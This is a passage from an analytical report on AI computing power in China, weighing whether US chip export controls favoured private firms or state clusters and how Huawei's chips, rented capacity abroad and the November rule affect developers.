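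The controls also strengthened the argument for central planning. MERICS quotes Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who complained in 2024 that competition among model developers had spread computing resources too thinly. Zhang wanted the state to coordinate them as it had coordinated the nuclear weapons and satellite programmes.

So far, such coordination has produced little. Peng Cheng Laboratory's China Computing Net is still mainly a register of machines. The national programme behind it began before the export controls.

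Some of the institutions that supposedly benefited from the controls also still wanted Nvidia chips. Live in the Future summarises an April 2026 investigation by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, into tenders from at least seven Chinese institutions. The institutions asked for "domestic chips" but specified more memory than any Chinese chip then in production had. Nvidia's H200, with 141 gigabytes, met the memory requirement. A few buyers may have been planning for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, announced with 144 gigabytes, but an institution that needed machines in the spring couldn't have used it.

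### The case that chipmakers gained

The controls may instead have hurt both groups of users and helped the companies selling them Chinese chips. Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026) reports that chip companies took seven of the top ten places in Hurun's list of Chinese AI firms, led by Cambricon, Moore Threads and MetaX. Rupert Hoogewerf, who publishes the Hurun rankings, partly credited tighter American controls for the chip companies' success.

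Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from about 90% before the export controls to 50% by May 2025, according to figures that Blablová and Rahman collected. Huxiu reports that the investment research firm Bernstein expects Nvidia's share to be 8% in 2026 and Huawei's to be above 50%. In ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei's chairman Eric Xu says that Huawei's Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's chips in China.

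The largest known orders for these chips come from private companies. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) values DeepSeek's planned order of 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 per chip. That is about $32,000 per H100e, nearly a fifth more than the price reported for H200s, and Huawei has since raised its prices. Chen (2026) writes in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* that ByteDance's planned purchase from Iluvatar could be one of the domestic industry's most important commercial successes.

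Trivium China (2026), a research firm that follows Chinese policy, makes the argument most sharply, but it blames Beijing. In April 2026, after Washington had agreed to consider sales of H200 chips to China, the firm called Beijing's refusal to let them in a "huge mistake" that protected the chip industry "at the direct expense of AI model companies". Chinese import policy, as well as American export controls, therefore contributed greatly to Huawei's gains in 2026.

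The controls also weakened Chinese chipmakers' products by restricting access to TSMC's factories and foreign memory, but they weakened these companies' main competitor too. For Huawei, the weaker competition evidently helped sales more than the restrictions hurt them, since its AI chip revenue may rise by 60% in 2026.

### How fast each pool has grown

No one publishes a history of private and state holdings, but a few sites and companies have figures for more than one date.

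| Computing power | Period | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's official total | First half of 2026 | 1.4 times |
| China Mobile and China Telecom | First half of 2026 | 1.3 times |
| DayOne campus in Johor, with ByteDance as DayOne's main customer | January to October 2026 | 2.1 times |
| Huawei's Horinger site | March to August 2026 | 4.3 times |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Late 2020 to October 2026 | 11 times |

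The two state operators grew slightly more slowly than the country as a whole, so they lost a little share while customers were using nearly all their capacity. The Johor and Horinger figures need more caution because they come from Epoch AI's models of individual sites, where a single new building can double computing power. Still, neither fits the idea that growth has moved to state-owned clusters, and Huawei kept the domestic chips that fill Horinger.

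Peng Cheng Laboratory's elevenfold increase over six years works out at about 50% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 500 large systems worldwide, found much faster growth between 2019 and early 2025. The leading public systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and the leading company systems by a factor of 2.7. The laboratory's progress was slow partly because American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC.

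Private budgets have also grown faster. Alibaba's capital spending was 67.7 billion yuan in the three months to June 2026, Tencent's was 52.8 billion and the search company Baidu's was 11.4 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, which draws on the credit-rating agency Moody's. Tencent's spending was 176% higher than a year earlier, and Baidu's had nearly tripled. The three companies spent 132 billion yuan ($20 billion) in one quarter, more than five times the direct state investment in computing centres that Reuters found for the whole of 2024. Only part of the private total went on AI chips, and the state figure leaves out the telecom operators' own budgets. But the gap is so wide that the state has probably not been catching up by spending more.

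### Which chips can train large models

Until recently, Chinese developers trained almost all their important models on Western chips. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained this way. Some came from joint projects with American, British or Australian institutions, which could get chips more easily. Excluding these joint projects, a clear majority still used Nvidia chips. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, appeared only in January 2024.

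Those findings are now dated, and newer data are harder to interpret. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, analysed the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in May 2026. They found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models and no sign of any hardware for at least 40%. Among developers that disclosed their hardware, Nvidia still dominated in both the United States and China, though Chinese developers increasingly used domestic chips as well.

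The method is probably biased towards Nvidia. Ríos and colleagues treated a mention of Nvidia's CUDA software as strong evidence of Nvidia chips, but a developer may include CUDA code only so that other people can run the model. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about smuggled or rented chips. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reaches a similar conclusion about the most advanced models.

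The best evidence for domestic chips comes from Meituan, a private company best known for food delivery. It said in June 2026 that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips. LongCat has 1.6 trillion weights but uses about 48 billion for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. That comes to about 10 trillion trillion operations, three times as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3 and about 1.4 times as many as state-owned China Telecom used for TeleChat2.

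Cunningham checked whether Meituan's account was technically possible. Meituan had described its chips as having less memory than an H800, which rules out the Ascend 910C and points to the older 910B or something similar. Fifty thousand 910Bs equal about 17,000 H100e. Assuming they ran at 30% of their rated speed while working and lost further time to failures, Cunningham estimated a training run of about 33 days. Meituan said it never had to restore an earlier copy of the model after a training problem, but it didn't publish the run's actual duration or failure rate. LongCat performs below the leading models, but the run was far larger than the post-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 1,000 Ascends.

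LongCat weakens the argument that Chinese chips are useful only for inference, but it doesn't show that they match Nvidia's. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300, a Blackwell chip, does as much training as eight to ten Ascend 910Cs or 950DTs. Based on their rated speeds, one GB300 would equal only about three to five. If Cunningham is right, the H100e figures overstate Ascends' computing power by a factor of 1.6 to 3 relative to Blackwells used for training.

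On that estimate, the roughly 13,000 Ascends running at Peng Cheng Laboratory could do the training work of 1,300 to 1,600 GB300s. The cluster planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would have more than 20 times that many Blackwell chips. The laboratory could still train a large model, but more slowly. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days to pretrain a model the size of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. At the same efficiency, the part of Cloud Brain III now running would need about four months, or longer if other users were sharing it.

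That covers only the final run, which Cunningham suggests may take a fifth or less of the computing a developer needs, with the rest going to experiments and smaller trial models. A laboratory that gets a big cluster for four months can finish one model, but to compete year after year it needs its own cluster or a long-term contract.

### Who is exposed to the next rule

ByteDance and Tencent are vulnerable if renting becomes harder. On the estimates above, ByteDance rents 47–88% of the computing power it uses, and Tencent rents 54–83%, not counting its Ascend chips. The rented chips are also the ones best suited to training. An operator abroad can lose the right to serve a Chinese customer within months, as the November rule has shown, while an H20 in Beijing keeps working whatever the US government decides.

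State clusters have almost no rented chips abroad to lose, but export controls could limit their growth. About two fifths of the rated output that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 depends on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. The stockpile is running out, so better enforcement against memory smuggling would leave fewer new chips for every Huawei customer.

A rule aimed at chipmaking would hurt both private companies and state clusters. Private companies now want more of the Huawei Ascend chips that state clusters use. If ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent respond to the November rule by ordering Ascends, city computing centres will have to compete with them for Huawei's limited output, unless officials set some aside. The November rule barely affects state clusters directly, but it could leave them with fewer chips or higher prices.

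Private companies also face restrictions from their own government. Beijing has let very few H200s into mainland China, even though Washington now considers export licences for them. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, estimates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China is getting almost none of that computing power. ByteDance and Tencent, which had planned large Nvidia purchases, are among the companies that stand to lose most.

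### Start-ups and investment after the November rule

The first private developers to report trouble were smaller than ByteDance or Tencent. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story from 26 November, reports on two of them:

| Company | Original timetable | Possible delay | Reported cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | GLM-5.5 in November 2026 | First quarter of 2027 or later | Safeguards against distillation, then the new rule |
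| Moonshot AI | A major model every six months | Twelve months or more between models | Complete loss of computing abroad |

Z.ai had already missed its target date when the rule took effect on 19 November, and the rule had little to do with it. One of Reuters' unnamed sources blamed American companies' safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, and the source expected the computing restrictions to cause further delay. On 23 November the company did release GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, compared with roughly 3 trillion planned for GLM-5.5.

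Nvidia hardware abroad was decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to a report in The Information cited by Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*. If Moonshot loses that hardware, Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. But this forecast assumes a complete loss of access, while the rule allows small rentals and licences remain possible. Moonshot also has an interest in telling investors and officials on both sides how serious the loss would be.

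Domestic chips are unlikely to fill the gap quickly. The 50,000 Ascend 950DTs in Cunningham's calculation are about a sixth of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and DeepSeek reportedly wants half. A start-up that has always rented would need money, chips and engineers who can adapt its software, while ByteDance and Tencent are seeking the same things with much larger budgets. The rule may therefore shift advantage within the private sector, from start-ups to big companies with their own chips.

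The rule may also reduce total investment by private companies as a whole. AsiaOne reports that three people told Reuters they expected Chinese cloud providers' AI investment to slow, and one expected Tencent's overall spending in 2027 to fall below its 2026 level. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." These are early expectations, but they suggest that Chinese suppliers can't absorb all the money that would have gone to Nvidia.

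Data centres in other Asian countries have started approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times. It also reports that the hourly rent for a B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. This 7% drop could have other causes. If the operators find new tenants, some of the capacity that Chinese developers used to train their models may go to their American competitors.

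### Whether the controls caused the private lead

Companies have overtaken governments as owners of AI computing power almost everywhere, including in countries that can buy any chip they want. Pilz and colleagues found that the private share of AI supercomputer capacity worldwide rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. American systems make up three quarters of the total in their data. American government laboratories were free to buy Nvidia chips, so export controls can't explain the change in the United States.

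Money can explain why China's private companies hold more computing power than its state laboratories. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of Colossus, a computer built by Elon Musk's company xAI, at $7 billion, compared with $600 million each for Frontier and El Capitan, the two most expensive government machines. Governments usually build a few systems for research, while companies build many because they also need to serve customers, and the income attracts further investment. ByteDance and Tencent have the same incentives as Google and Meta, so the two Chinese companies' lead over Peng Cheng Laboratory may owe little to the controls.

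However, the worldwide trend doesn't prove that the same happened in China. Pilz and colleagues' dataset covered only 10% to 20% of global capacity and about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. They also counted any company-owned system as private unless a government shared ownership or had paid for more than a quarter of it. Under that definition, China Telecom's clusters could count as private.

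The timing makes the effect of the controls even harder to isolate. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the first American controls, and private companies everywhere began buying more chips. Simply comparing China before and after October 2022 would therefore mix the two effects. Some of the expansion abroad also began before the controls. Huxiu reports that a Johor data centre with ByteDance as its main tenant opened in October 2022, so construction must have begun before the controls were announced. ByteDance may have wanted it for TikTok's ordinary servers.

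A better test would compare the change in China with the change in similar countries that faced no controls. Suppose the private share rose by 40 percentage points in those countries after 2022 and by 25 points in China. If nothing else differed, the controls would have lowered the private share in China by 15 points. A rise of 55 points in China would suggest that the controls favoured private companies. Such a country is hard to find, because only the United States has internet companies as large as China's, and its government doesn't build computing centres through dozens of cities.

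Comparing holders inside China avoids that problem. The Entity List includes both private and state bodies, which makes it possible to separate the effect of ownership from the effect of losing access to Nvidia:

| | Could legally buy Nvidia's chips for China | On the Entity List |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Private** | DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s | iFlytek trained Spark 3.5 on Chinese chips; Zhipu has trained on Ascends |
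| **State** | The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trained on A800s before its listing; many city centres bought Ascends | Sugon and the Shenzhen supercomputing centre built machines with Chinese processors |

iFlytek has been on the list since 2019 and Zhipu since January 2025. Zhipu was also the only notable laboratory for which Ríos and colleagues found Ascends in disclosed training documents. In these cases, access to Nvidia predicts the choice of chip better than ownership does: a private company that loses access turns to Huawei, and a state laboratory that has access buys Nvidia. City computing centres are the exception, probably because local governments wanted to support Huawei.

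A handful of cases aren't conclusive, especially as companies that switch to Chinese chips have good reason to advertise it. But these cases make it likely that both kinds of holder would have bought more from Nvidia without the controls. Private companies would have gained more computing power than state holders, because they had far more money to spend. On this evidence, the controls probably narrowed the private lead in China, even though private companies made such good use of the gaps in them.

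Measuring the effect would require quarterly figures for each large Chinese holder since about 2019, including the chip type, the date of installation and a separate entry for rented machines. The National Data Administration's register of computing centres may contain some of this data for recent years, but it would not cover machines rented abroad. Oracle and the other operators that lease out those machines probably have the best records of them.
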